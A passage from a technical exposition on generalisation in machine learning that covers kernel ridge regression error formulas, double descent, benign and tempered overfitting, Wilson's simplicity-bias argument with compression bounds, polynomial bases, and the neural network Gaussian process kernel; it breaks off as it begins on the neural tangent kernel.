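In the straight-line example, an exact fit between two readings is a weighted average of the two, with weights 1 − u and u at a fraction u of the way across. The noise it copies has variance $(1-u)^2+u^2$ times σ², and this factor averages 2/3 over the gap. In the gaps at either end, where the curve runs to zero, the average is 1/3. Ten random points make eleven gaps, each equally likely to contain the next input, so the copied noise averages (9 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3)/11 = 0.61. The true test error is therefore about 1.61, while the formula gives 1.91. As n grows, the true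 value tends to 5/3 and the formula's value to 2. The formula correctly predicts that the fit copies a constant fraction of the noise, but it overestimates that fraction.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, prove that the formula is accurate under weaker conditions than earlier proofs needed. Those proofs required Gaussian-like behaviour for all components and a very smooth target. Misiakiewicz and Saeed instead split the components into a leading group and the rest. The values of the leading eigenfunctions must not be too heavy-tailed, and the contribution of the other components to K must be close to a fixed diagonal matrix. They verify these conditions for kernels on a high-dimensional sphere that depend only on the angle between two points. The formula also agrees well with experiments on images of digits, where nobody can verify such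 conditions directly.

The formula requires the spectrum and the true function, which an investigator does not have. But it also implies that the training error is $(\lambda/n\kappa)^2$ times the test error. In the worked case this ratio is 0.54, so the test error of 1.165 corresponds to a training error of 0.63. Since κ is roughly one over the trace of $(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the ratio can be estimated from the data alone, and dividing the training error by it gives an estimate of the test error. This method is called generalised cross-validation. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under their conditions, the estimate is accurate uniformly over a range of penalties that includes λ = 0.

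### Double descent

The formula also explains the peak that Hogg and Villar found near p = n. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2022) works out the simplest case, in which the p features are independent and all p eigenvalues equal one. The squares of the true coefficients add up to r², and n and p grow together with γ = p/n held constant.

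When p is smaller than n and there is no penalty, κ is zero and every learnability is one. The factor is n/(n − p) and there is no unlearned signal. When p is larger than n, the n units of learnability divide equally among p components, so each gets n/p. Putting these values into the formula and subtracting the noise in the new reading gives the excess error that Hastie and colleagues prove:

$$\frac{\sigma^2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\ \text{ for } \gamma<1, \qquad r^2\Big(1-\frac1\gamma\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma-1}\ \text{ for } \gamma>1.$$

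Both expressions go to infinity at γ = 1. Just below that point, the fit has almost as many coefficients as readings, so it fits the noise in nearly all of them. Above γ = 1, the minimum-norm rule spreads the noise over more coefficients, and the copied noise falls as σ²/(γ − 1). Meanwhile the unlearned signal grows, because n readings constrain only n of the p directions. Its share, 1 − n/p, is the fraction Xie and colleagues found for equal weights on evenly spaced points.

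With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the excess errors are as follows. Predicting zero gives 5.

| Parameters per data point, γ | No penalty | Best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 9.00 | 1.59 |
| 1 | infinite | 1.79 |
| 1.1 | 10.45 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.59 |

Double descent alone is therefore not a reason to choose a large p. In this example the error past the peak never falls below about 3.47, while a fit with half as many parameters as data points has an error of 1. If the noise variance is at least as large as r², no exact fit with p above n beats predicting zero. A large p can help when the features are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables that determine the response, because each new feature helps to average out the measurement noise. Hastie and colleagues find that for natural settings of this kind the error keeps falling past the peak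 and is lowest when p is much larger than n.

A ridge penalty removes the peak by limiting the factor. Each learnability is at most one, so the sum of their squares is at most the effective dimension, n − λ/κ, and the factor is at most nκ/λ. In the equal-variance case the best penalty is λ = pσ²/r², the noise variance divided by the average squared coefficient. Hastie and colleagues normalise the squared error by n, so in their notation the best penalty is σ²γ/r². They also prove that, in the limit, choosing λ by leave-one-out cross-validation does as well as using the best value.

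### More features and more data

In the set-up behind the table, a larger p also makes the task harder, because the same total signal is spread over more directions. The right-hand column still rises with p, but this doesn't show that fewer parameters are better whenever the penalty is well chosen. To isolate the effect of model size, one has to keep the task the same.

*More Is Better in Modern Machine Learning* (Simon, Karkada and colleagues, 2023) extends the test-error formula to ridge regression on p randomly drawn features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a network with one hidden layer. It proves that, with the best λ for each n and p, the test error never rises as n or p grows, and strictly falls if the kernel can learn any part of the target. The best random-feature model for any task therefore has infinitely many features, which makes it ridge regression with the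 limiting kernel.

More features bring the sampled kernel closer to its limit. They can also raise total learnability, since the effective dimension cannot exceed the number of training examples n or the number of features p. Tuning λ only partly offsets the extra ridge penalty that Jacot and colleagues found in models with few features.

The proof is about the formula, so it relies on the same Gaussian assumption, now applied to the random features as well as the data. It also requires the best λ, since with other values the error can still peak at p = n. It compares only models that sample the same kernel, so it does not show that the infinite model predicts well.

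### How much ridge a fit needs

If the true function looks like a draw from the Gaussian process with the chosen kernel, each $v_j^2$ is $\mu_j$ on average, and the best penalty is the noise variance, λ = σ². This is the Bayesian result from the derivation of the Gaussian process mean, and the best penalty in the equal-variance case is a special case of it. Real targets often have more of their signal on the leading components than such a draw, and the best penalty is then smaller than the noise variance and sometimes zero.

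In *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, the best penalty in cross-validation was clearly positive. With all the genes, five of the ten measurements had their lowest error at the smallest penalty tested, and for four others a penalty near zero was almost as good as the best one.

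The equation for κ explains how this can happen. Suppose the eigenvalues beyond the m-th are all much smaller than κ. Each term $\mu_j/(\mu_j+\kappa)$ in the tail is then close to $\mu_j/\kappa$, and the equation becomes

$$\sum_{j\le m}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa} + \frac{\lambda + \sum_{j>m}\mu_j}{\kappa} \approx n.$$

The sum of the small eigenvalues appears in the same place as λ, so a long tail of weak components acts as a ridge penalty. Kobak and colleagues prove a version of this. If q columns of random numbers with variance λ/q are added to the data, the minimum-norm fit approaches the ridge fit with penalty λ as q goes to infinity.

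The tail of weak directions can penalise the fit more than is needed. One of their simulations had 64 data points and 1,000 mildly correlated predictors. One strong direction carried the whole signal, and the other 999 directions were weak, with variance one. The weak directions act roughly like a penalty of 999, and the best explicit penalty was −150, which cancels part of that. Richards, Mourtada and Rosasco (2021), in *Asymptotics of Ridge (less) Regression under General Source Condition*, reach a similar conclusion using random matrix theory. In a model with strong and weak features, an exact fit can predict better than a fit with any positive penalty, even when the data are noisy, provided the noise is not too large and the coefficients on the strong features are larger than the ridge penalty assumes.

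For kernels whose spectrum follows a power law, the condition has a simple form. Let $\mu_j = j^{-\alpha}$ and $v_j^2 = j^{-\beta}$ for large j, so that a larger β means a target with less signal on the remote components. Simon and colleagues show in their paper on random features that, as n grows, the best fit has a vanishing ratio of training error to test error if and only if

$$\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2 \le \frac{\beta-\alpha}{\alpha(\alpha-1)},$$

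where $\sigma_{\text{rel}}^2$ is the noise variance divided by the test error that an exact fit would have without noise. If α = 2 and β = 3, the noise may be up to half that error. A positive penalty that leaves a noticeable training error then makes the prediction worse by a constant factor, so fitting the data almost exactly is necessary for the best result, not merely harmless. If β = α, the target resembles a draw from the process and the condition allows no noise at all, in agreement with λ = σ².

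Relative noise is measured here against the signal that an exact fit misses, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(\beta-1)}$ as n grows. If the noise variance stays constant, it eventually exceeds any multiple of the missed signal, and a positive penalty is then better. The result therefore applies to tasks with little noise. Simon and colleagues found such conditions on three standard image collections, using kernels derived from convolutional networks (networks that apply the same small filters across an image). A ridge near zero was best on these collections, but after they added noise to the labels, a positive penalty was best.

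### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

When there is substantial noise and no penalty, the outcome depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, classify learning methods by what happens to the test error as n grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches σ², the best achievable, tempered if it approaches a larger finite value, and catastrophic if it grows without bound. They apply the test-error formula to exact kernel fits and obtain these cases:

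| Overfitting | Spectrum | Limit of the test error | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1/(j (log j)^α), α > 1 | σ² | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension |
| Tempered | j^(−α), α > 1 | ασ² | Laplace kernel, exp(−distance/width) |
| Catastrophic | j^(−log j) or faster | Infinite | Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/width²) |

In the worked case, α = 2 and the factor for n data points is 4n/(2n + 1), which tends to 2, in agreement with the table. For the Laplace kernel in d dimensions, α = 1 + 1/d, so the excess error is about σ²/d and the fit gets closer to benign as the dimension rises. With any fixed positive λ, the limit is σ² for all these spectra.

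The idea of benign overfitting comes from a 2020 paper by Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler on linear regression. Its condition, which Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, recover from the formula, concerns the tail of the spectrum after the first k eigenvalues. Two effective ranks describe the tail:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{j>k}\mu_j}{\mu_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{j>k}\mu_j\big)^2}{\sum_{j>k}\mu_j^2}.$$

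For a tail of m equal eigenvalues, $r_k$ and $R_k$ both equal m. Overfitting is benign if there is a k much smaller than n for which $R_k$ is much larger than n. The fit can then use the k leading components for the signal and spread the noise thinly over the many others, where it has little effect on predictions at new inputs. The fit also recovers the signal only if $r_0$ is small compared with n.

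Zhou and colleagues also prove that, at finite n and for any target, the exact fit's test error is at most $n/(n-\sum_j L_j^2)$ times that of the best ridge fit, with the factor evaluated at λ = 0. In the worked case the ratio of test errors is 1.906/1.162 = 1.64, against a bound of 1.905. The factor itself is at most $(1-k/n)^{-2}(1-n/R_k)^{-1}$. With 1,000 data points, ten strong features and 100,000 equally weak ones whose variances add up to one, this comes to 1.031, so overfitting raises the test error by at most about 3% over the best ridge fit.

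A power law has no suitable k, because $R_k$ is then proportional to k. For α = 2, $R_k$ is about 3k, so it cannot be much larger than n when k is much smaller than n. Zhou and colleagues reduce the classification to the limit of $k/r_k$ for large k. Overfitting is benign if the limit is zero, tempered if it is finite and positive, and catastrophic if it is infinite. For a power law the limit is α − 1, which also multiplies σ² in the excess error that Mallinar and colleagues give.

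These results rely on the Gaussian assumption, except where later work has removed it. *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum* (2024) gives rigorous bounds for kernels with polynomial and exponential spectra. It confirms that the Gaussian kernel overfits catastrophically and the Laplace kernel does not, but it also reports cases where the behaviour differs qualitatively from what the Gaussian assumption predicts.

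Medvedev, Vardi and Srebro (2024) show in *Overfitting Behaviour of Gaussian Kernel Ridgeless Regression* that, in a fixed dimension, an exact fit with a Gaussian kernel never approaches the best achievable error, even with the best kernel width for each n. With enough noise, the fit is always worse than predicting zero. They do find benign overfitting when the dimension grows with n, in one case more slowly than any power of n. Like Zhou and colleagues, they rely on the test-error formula.

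An astronomer's noisy readings over time are a fixed-dimension case, so the evidence favours a positive λ. Neural networks seem to be tempered too. Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks on data with some deliberately wrong labels until the networks fitted every label. The test error rose with the share of wrong labels and levelled off above the optimum as the training set grew. Networks came close to the optimum when training was stopped early.

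### No spectrum suits every target

The learnabilities of all components add up to at most n, so changing the kernel can raise learnability for some functions only by lowering it for others. At λ = 0, the total is the same for every kernel and data distribution. Designing a kernel therefore means choosing how to divide this total among functions.

A bad allocation can make data harmful. In the eigenlearning paper, Simon and colleagues calculate what the first few data points do to the error on a noiseless target that consists of a single component. The error rises above that of predicting zero if the component's eigenvalue is below

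$$\frac{\sum_j\mu_j^2}{2\big(\sum_j\mu_j+\lambda\big)}.$$

For the spectrum 1/j² without a penalty, this threshold is 0.33, so the first few readings worsen the prediction for every component except the first. The fit wrongly represents the target as one of the functions that the kernel favours. This early increase in error differs from the double-descent peak, which needs a spectrum that drops sharply near the n-th eigenvalue.

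Parity is an extreme example. Each input is a list of d entries, each 1 or −1, and the target is 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of 1s is even or odd. The rule is simple, but for a kernel that treats all directions alike, parity has the smallest eigenvalue among about $2^{d-1}$ components if d is odd, so its learnability from n examples is at most $n/2^{d-1}$. To cut the mean squared error to a quarter of what predicting zero gives, such a kernel needs at least $2^{d-2}$ examples. For d = 21, that is 524,288 of the roughly two million possible inputs. Adding features cannot help, because the limit holds even with infinitely many.

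Ridge regression can predict much better if its kernel encodes knowledge about the target. Learning a smooth function generally requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the input dimension, which is known as the curse of dimensionality. Favero's thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies the kernels of infinitely wide convolutional networks, which process an input in small neighbouring patches. If the target is also local, meaning that it depends on such patches, these kernels adapt to its spatial scale and avoid the curse.

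## The view that a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

A ridge fit can predict well with any number of parameters if its feature weights suit the target. Wilson argues that deep networks are another example, and that understanding them "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". On this view, the number of parameters was always a poor measure of complexity, ordinary linear models also show benign overfitting and double descent, and decades-old theory explains both.

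The argument relies on what Wilson calls a soft inductive bias. An inductive bias is anything that leads a learning method to one function instead of another when both fit the data equally well. Some biases are restrictions that rule functions out, such as limiting a polynomial to degree two or sharing filters in a convolutional network. A soft bias rules nothing out but penalises some functions more than others, as a ridge penalty with feature weights does.

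A restriction that excludes the true function does harm that more data cannot fix, whereas enough data can overcome a soft bias. Wilson's evidence from networks comes from a 2021 method by Finzi, Benton and Wilson that biases a network towards a symmetry without enforcing it. On molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate, a soft preference for rotational symmetry worked as well as building the symmetry in. Where the data had only an approximate symmetry, or none, the soft preference worked much better than building the symmetry in.

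### A polynomial whose penalty grows with degree

Wilson's running example is a polynomial $\sum_j \beta_j t^j$ of high degree J, fitted by minimising

$$\|Y - X\beta\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=0}^{J} c^{\,j}\beta_j^2, \qquad c > 1.$$

With c = 2, the coefficient of $t^{10}$ costs 1,024 times as much as the constant. This is a weighted ridge fit with feature weights $c^{-j}$, so for inputs between −1 and 1 the kernel converges as J grows:

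$$\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\Big(\frac{st}{c}\Big)^j = \frac{1}{1 - st/c}.$$

As the degree rises, the fit therefore approaches a Gaussian process mean, and further increases soon change nothing. Wilson fits a polynomial of degree 150 with such a penalty to simple data, complicated data and pure noise. The polynomial describes the structured data reasonably well and can still fit the noise exactly.

If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is close to that line but includes small higher-order terms, because a squared penalty always gives some weight to the more heavily penalised terms. Wilson's claim that the fit will be the line, with no higher terms, is therefore only nearly right. For the data values −1/2 at t = −1/2 and 1/2 at t = 1/2, with c = 2 and an exact fit, the limiting curve is about $0.984t + 0.062t^3$ plus smaller terms. It predicts 1.05 at t = 1, where the line would give 1.

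Wilson then compares three models on three regression problems of varying complexity, averaging each result over 100 fits. The models are a polynomial of degree 2, an ordinary polynomial of degree 15, and a polynomial of degree 15 with the growing penalty. The penalised polynomial does at least as well as both others on every problem and at every size of training set. It matches the degree 2 polynomial when data are scarce and the ordinary degree 15 polynomial when data are plentiful. We would expect this from the test-error formula when most of the signal is at low degrees. The same penalty would hurt if most of the signal were at high degrees.

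Textbooks have often used polynomials to teach the opposite lesson. Bishop's *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006) chooses the degree by the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model would generate the training data before seeing them. For a Gaussian process with noise variance σ², its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12 Y^\top(K_p+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}Y - \tfrac12\log\det(K_p+\sigma^2 I) - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

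The first term is low when the data look unlike draws from the model, and the second is low when the model spreads its probability over many possible data sets. Bishop's calculation favours a polynomial of intermediate degree. Wilson attributes this to the prior, which gives every coefficient the same variance, as an ordinary ridge penalty does. If that variance is one, a random high-degree polynomial has variance $1/(1-t^2)$ at t, which is 1 at t = 0 and about 50 at t = 0.99, and few real data sets look like that. If the $j$th coefficient instead has prior variance $2^{-j}$, the variance at t = 0.99 is about 2. Once $K_p$ has converged, further terms leave the marginal likelihood unchanged, so there is no reason to stop at an intermediate degree. Wilson notes that *Occam's Razor* (Rasmussen and Ghahramani, 2000) had shown that the marginal likelihood favours high-order Fourier models when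 the prior variance shrinks with order.

### A Gaussian process on random labels

If the argument is right, a model with a fixed kernel should reproduce the random-label experiment of Zhang and colleagues. Wilson and Izmailov tested this with a Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020). With random labels, the model reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.4% on the test images, about the rate of guessing. With the true labels, it reached 72.8% on the training images and 54.3% on the test images. They distinguish a model's support, the range of functions it can represent, from its inductive bias, which makes some of those functions more probable than others. The Gaussian process can represent the random labelling but gives it a low probability. On a two-class version of the task, the Gaussian process's approximate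 marginal likelihood fell steadily as they corrupted more labels, as did that of a Bayesian neural network on CIFAR-10.

The training accuracy on the true labels was only 72.8%, so those figures do not show an exact fit that generalises. In the 2025 paper, a Gaussian process fits CIFAR-10 exactly as the number of altered labels grows, and its test performance is reasonable and declines gradually.

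This shows that neural networks are not the only models that can memorise noise and also learn from real labels. But the Gaussian process is much less accurate. Even without random cropping and weight decay, the test accuracy of Zhang and colleagues' network was about 31 percentage points higher.

### Bounding the error by the length of a description

Wilson's formal case rests mainly on the countable-hypothesis bound. Take any countable list of functions h, such as all the networks that a computer can store, and give each one a weight P(h) before seeing the data, so that the weights add up to at most one. Let R(h) be the test error rate and $\hat R(h)$ the error rate on n independent training examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function on the list satisfies

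$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality. For one function fixed in advance, the probability that the training error falls short of the test error by ε or more is at most $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. We choose ε separately for each function h so that this bound equals δP(h). The bounds add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, every function's training error falls short of its test error by less than its ε. This includes the function that training selects.

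One way to assign the weights is to choose a code that describes every function in bits, and to set P(h) to $2^{-b}$ if the description of h has b bits. The bound then depends on how far the trained model can be compressed. The ideal version uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the function. This length can't be computed in general, but any compressed file gives an upper limit on it. Neither the number of parameters nor the size of the list appears in the bound, so a network with a billion parameters can have a strong guarantee if its trained state fits in a small enough file.

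How short the description must be depends on n, the number of training examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With δ = 0.05, guaranteeing that the test error is within ten percentage points of the training error requires a description no longer than about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. Above about 18 kilobytes, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. Zhang and colleagues' network of 1.65 million parameters takes up 6.6 megabytes at the usual 32 bits per parameter, far too much for a useful bound without compression. Useful bounds on data sets of this size therefore need severe compression. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who bounded the CIFAR-10 error of a model with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability. The description length allowed for a given guarantee grows in proportion to n, and later work on larger data sets has obtained informative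 bounds for language models with billions of parameters.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one function to a probability distribution Q over functions that all perform well. They replace the description length with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior P, which measures how much the data have changed the distribution. If many functions near the trained one work equally well, the divergence is small. For Gaussian processes and Bayesian networks, a higher marginal likelihood corresponds to a tighter PAC-Bayes bound.

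*Understanding deep learning (still) requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restates the group's earlier position and proposes that a useful measure of generalisation must differ between a network trained on natural labels and one trained on random labels. Classical capacity is the same in both cases, but description length differs. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, and a network that reproduces them from the images needs a description at least that long on average. This is more than the 18 kilobytes (144,000 bits) at which the bound becomes useless. Wilson concludes that compressibility is the "precise formal measure" of simplicity that Zhang and colleagues had found missing, and complains that their 2021 article gives PAC-Bayes a single sentence.

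### Why the basis matters once p exceeds n

Polynomials also provide a test of the claim that large models generalise well when something favours simple solutions. Two bases for polynomials are the monomials $1, t, t^2, \dots$ and the Legendre polynomials, which are orthogonal on $[-1, 1]$ and oscillate more as their degree increases.

When p is at most n, the choice of basis doesn't affect the fitted curve, because both bases describe the same set of curves and least squares picks the one closest to the data. When p exceeds n, the minimum-norm rule picks the exact fit whose coefficients have the smallest norm. A curve can have small coefficients in one basis and very large ones in another, so the two bases, which have different kernels, can give different fits.

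For monomials with equal weights, the kernel tends to 1/(1 − st), which is the growing-penalty kernel with c = 1. The Legendre basis has a mild built-in penalty on higher degrees. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the average square of the j-th standard Legendre polynomial is 1/(2j + 1), which shrinks with degree. For its term to have an average square of one, the degree-10 polynomial needs a squared coefficient of 21, while the constant needs 1. Chebyshev polynomials, a third common basis, have the same amplitude at every degree and so have no such penalty.

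A single reading shows how differently these bases behave. Suppose the reading is y = 1 at t = 0. The minimum-norm fits give the following predictions at t = 1/2:

| Degree | Monomials | Legendre | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.000002 |

The Chebyshev fit collapses to zero away from the data, like the equally weighted sines in the earlier example. The Legendre fit is collapsing too, but only in proportion to 1/log p, because its effective weights fall off as 1/j, just too slowly for the kernel sum to converge. Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) prove the collapse for Chebyshev polynomials with any number of readings in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*. In the limit, even a constant usually approximates the target better. They conjecture that Legendre fits approach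 the same limit more slowly.

Monomials look best with one reading, but they can do badly when neighbouring readings disagree. Suppose the true curve is zero everywhere and noise produces the readings 0 at t = 0 and 0.2 at t = 0.1. The limiting monomial fit is 1.98t/(1 − 0.1t), which continues the slope caused by the noise across the whole interval and reaches 2.2 at t = 1. The Legendre fit of degree 10,000 is only about 0.03 there. The monomial kernel is so smooth that a rough curve has a very large norm, and matching noisy neighbours produces large swings elsewhere, as in the Gaussian kernel's catastrophic overfitting.

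The same thing happens with more data. With 50 noisy readings of a steep wave-like function between −1 and 1, a polynomial of degree 49 passes through every reading in either basis and has a root-mean-square test error of tens of millions. At degree 10,000, the monomial fit is still useless, partly because the matrix is too close to singular for accurate computer arithmetic. The Legendre fit still passes through every reading, but its error is 0.216, about the same as the 0.212 of a degree-5 polynomial. With 600 readings, the high-degree Legendre fits beat every low-degree polynomial. This advantage may not hold on real data. In a Legendre regression on 5,000 rows of California house prices, the typical error was about $64,400 at degree 10 and about $76,000 at degree 40,000.

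An online demonstration of double descent drew an objection on this point. Its text mentioned polynomial regression, but its code used Legendre polynomials. When a reader switched to monomials, the fit of degree 100,000 looked worse than the fit of degree 20. One of the demonstration's creators agreed that the basis matters and compared it to the architecture of a neural network, because both change which solution gradient descent reaches.

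Fabregues and Simsek, in *Overfitting of Polynomial Regression with Overparameterization*, apply the theory of the previous section to the same question. For inputs spread uniformly between −1 and 1, they calculate the threshold that separates learned from unlearned components, which plays the role of κ. The threshold depends on the number of polynomial features, the number of readings and the ridge penalty. They use it to explain why overparameterised polynomial fits overfit.

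Once p is large, one must still choose how steeply to penalise high degrees. Lavie and colleagues rescale the Legendre polynomials so that their average squares fall off as $j^{-k}$, where k = 1 is roughly the standard scaling, and average the test error over three targets. When there are fewer parameters than data points, k has no effect and the error depends heavily on p. With many more parameters than data points, almost any p works and the error depends on k, though only weakly over a wide range. This is good evidence for Wilson's advice to choose a large model with a soft penalty, at least for targets like these.

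Which basis is well behaved depends on the target function, so monomials are not always the wrong choice. When Wein and Wojtowytsch interpolate $t^{99}$ at 15 evenly spaced points, the high-degree monomial fits beat the unique interpolating polynomial of degree 14. For the Runge function $1/(1+25t^2)$ and for $|t|$, the monomial fits oscillate widely at the ends of the interval, even when the points are chosen so that the lowest-degree interpolant is known to converge as the number of points grows.

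### The objection that simplicity needs a language

The polynomial and Gaussian process examples show that a very flexible model need not overfit. The main objection to Wilson's case is that they do not establish that a preference for simple functions also explains why trained networks find good functions of photographs or text. The examples work because someone chose a penalty or kernel that suits the data, whereas nobody chose a deep network's preference, and it is not obvious what that preference is.

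Sterkenburg and colleagues argue the same point from philosophy. They know of no counterpart to the classical guarantee for the simplicity of a single function, because that simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. The three polynomial bases illustrate this, since each minimum-norm fit is the simplest exact fit in its own coordinates. Sterkenburg goes further in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), arguing that every predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length and so has some simplicity bias. Saying that networks have a simplicity bias therefore explains nothing unless one specifies which bias they have.

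Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss the compression bounds. The theorem is valid, but the bound is tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under the chosen prior. This is an assumption about the learning problem, which Lotfi and colleagues support by pointing to how much structure real data has. The bound can therefore certify a trained network, but it doesn't explain why training on photographs produces a compressible one.

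Wilson argues that the choice of programming language matters little. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a translation program, which Wilson puts at kilobytes at most, negligible beside data sets of terabytes. This argument is convincing for very large training sets but not for CIFAR-10, where one extra kilobyte of description alone can raise the bound by as much as 24 percentage points.

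Even with the language settled, "simple" can mean different things. Parity takes one line of code, yet it is among the hardest functions to learn for a kernel that treats all directions alike. The Gaussian process and the penalised polynomial favour smooth functions, while Wilson's claim about networks concerns short programs. The success of smooth functions in one or two dimensions is therefore weak evidence that networks prefer short programs on images.

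Wilson offers more direct evidence on that claim. A 2024 paper by Goldblum and colleagues found that language models tend to generate low-complexity sequences, and that this tendency is stronger in larger models. Goldblum and colleagues also argued that real-world data have the same tendency, which would explain why one architecture works on many kinds of data. Larger networks also tend to have a lower effective dimension after training. Wilson suggests this is because parameter settings that generalise well take up a growing share of the space of good fits as networks grow, but calls the question open. In support, Wilson cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew parameters at random until they found a setting with low training loss. The resulting networks generalised competitively with conventionally trained ones, so the preference cannot come entirely from the training method.

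A preference for simple functions does not always help. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which the usual networks are too strongly biased towards simple functions. They examined tabular data, regression, algorithmic problems, and cases where a network learns a misleading shortcut. Learning the activation function (the nonlinear step between layers) from the data improved generalisation on some of these tasks.

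### What Wilson concedes

Wilson does not claim that deep learning is fully understood, and names representation learning as largely what sets networks apart from other models. A network's basis functions have parameters v of their own, which training adjusts along with the coefficients:

$$f(x) = \sum_j \beta_j\, g_j(x; v).$$

Adjusting v changes the kernel and therefore which inputs count as similar. Wilson's example is predicting the angle of a face in a photograph. Photographs of different people at the same angle can be far apart in pixel distance. A fixed kernel can still predict 60 degrees by interpolation if the training set contains many faces at 59 and 61 degrees. If the training set contains only distant angles, pixel distances are of little use, but a network can learn a representation in which faces at similar angles are close together.

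This is a large concession, because the polynomial and the Gaussian process on CIFAR-10 both use a fixed basis and adapt only the coefficients to the labels. These examples support the claim that overfitting in large models needs no special theory, but they cannot show how a network learns a good basis, which may explain most of the 31-point gap between the Gaussian process and the network. Wilson replies that learned representations are not exclusive to networks either. Researchers have studied how to learn kernels from data for decades, and deep kernel learning uses a network to supply the inputs of a Gaussian process, which gives infinitely many basis functions that also adapt. But Wilson grants that networks are unusually efficient at learning a basis in high dimensions, and that the reason is "not entirely clear".

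## The view that a wide network is a ridge fit with a fixed kernel

Training can change a network's basis by an amount that depends on the network's width (the number of units in each hidden layer) and the scale of its weights. Under one common scaling, the change shrinks towards zero as the width grows. Two theorems then hold for any given data set. First, an infinitely wide network with random weights is a draw from a Gaussian process. Second, gradient descent on the squared error turns that draw into a ridge fit with a vanishing penalty, whose kernel depends on the architecture but not on the labels.

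Using these theorems to explain why practical networks generalise requires the further assumption that those networks are close enough to the limit for the theorems to describe them approximately.

### Random networks and the NNGP kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of m units:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x).$$

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image. Unit j multiplies them by its input weights $w_j$, adds up the products and applies the activation function ρ. The network combines the results using the output weights $a_j$. Before training, all the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one.

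The initial output is therefore a sum of m independent terms with the same distribution, divided by √m. By the central limit theorem, it becomes Gaussian as m grows. The outputs at any finite set of inputs also become jointly Gaussian, so the limit is a Gaussian process. Its mean is zero because each $a_j$ averages to zero. In the product $f(x)f(x')$, the terms that mix two different units average to zero and $a_j^2$ averages to one, which leaves the covariance

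$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_w\big[\rho(w\cdot x)\,\rho(w\cdot x')\big].$$

This is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. Radford Neal derived the correspondence in 1994. According to the review *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021), it requires only independent weights with finite variance, which need not be Gaussian, and later work extended it to convolutional and attention networks.

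The expectation has a closed form for the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For two inputs of length one at an angle ψ,

$$k(x,x') = \frac{1}{2\pi}\big(\sin\psi + (\pi-\psi)\cos\psi\big).$$

Lee, Bahri and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, extend the argument to deep networks by letting the layers become infinitely wide one after another. Once a layer is infinitely wide, the values that enter the next activation function are themselves draws from a Gaussian process, so the kernel of each layer follows from the one below:

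$$k_l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(u)\rho(v)\big].$$

Here u and v are Gaussian variables with mean zero, variances $k_{l-1}(x,x)$ and $k_{l-1}(x',x')$, and covariance $k_{l-1}(x,x')$. The constants $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ set the variances of the weights and of the biases, which are the terms added to each unit's sum. The recursion starts from $k_0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,x\cdot x'/d$ for inputs with d entries.

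Adding layers changes how similar two inputs are under the kernel. With ReLU units and no biases, two inputs at right angles have a correlation of 0.32 after one hidden layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. As depth increases without limit, the correlation between any two inputs tends to 1.

Conditioning this process on the data gives the earlier formula for the Gaussian process mean, with the NNGP kernel. This mean is the exact Bayesian prediction of an infinitely wide network and can be computed without training a network. Training only the output weights by gradient descent gives the same average prediction, because the hidden units are then random features of the kind that Rahimi and Recht introduced.

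### The neural tangent kernel

In practice, gradient descent adjusts every layer. Let θ be the list of all p parameters and let training minimise half the sum of squared errors. If the steps are very small, the parameters move according to

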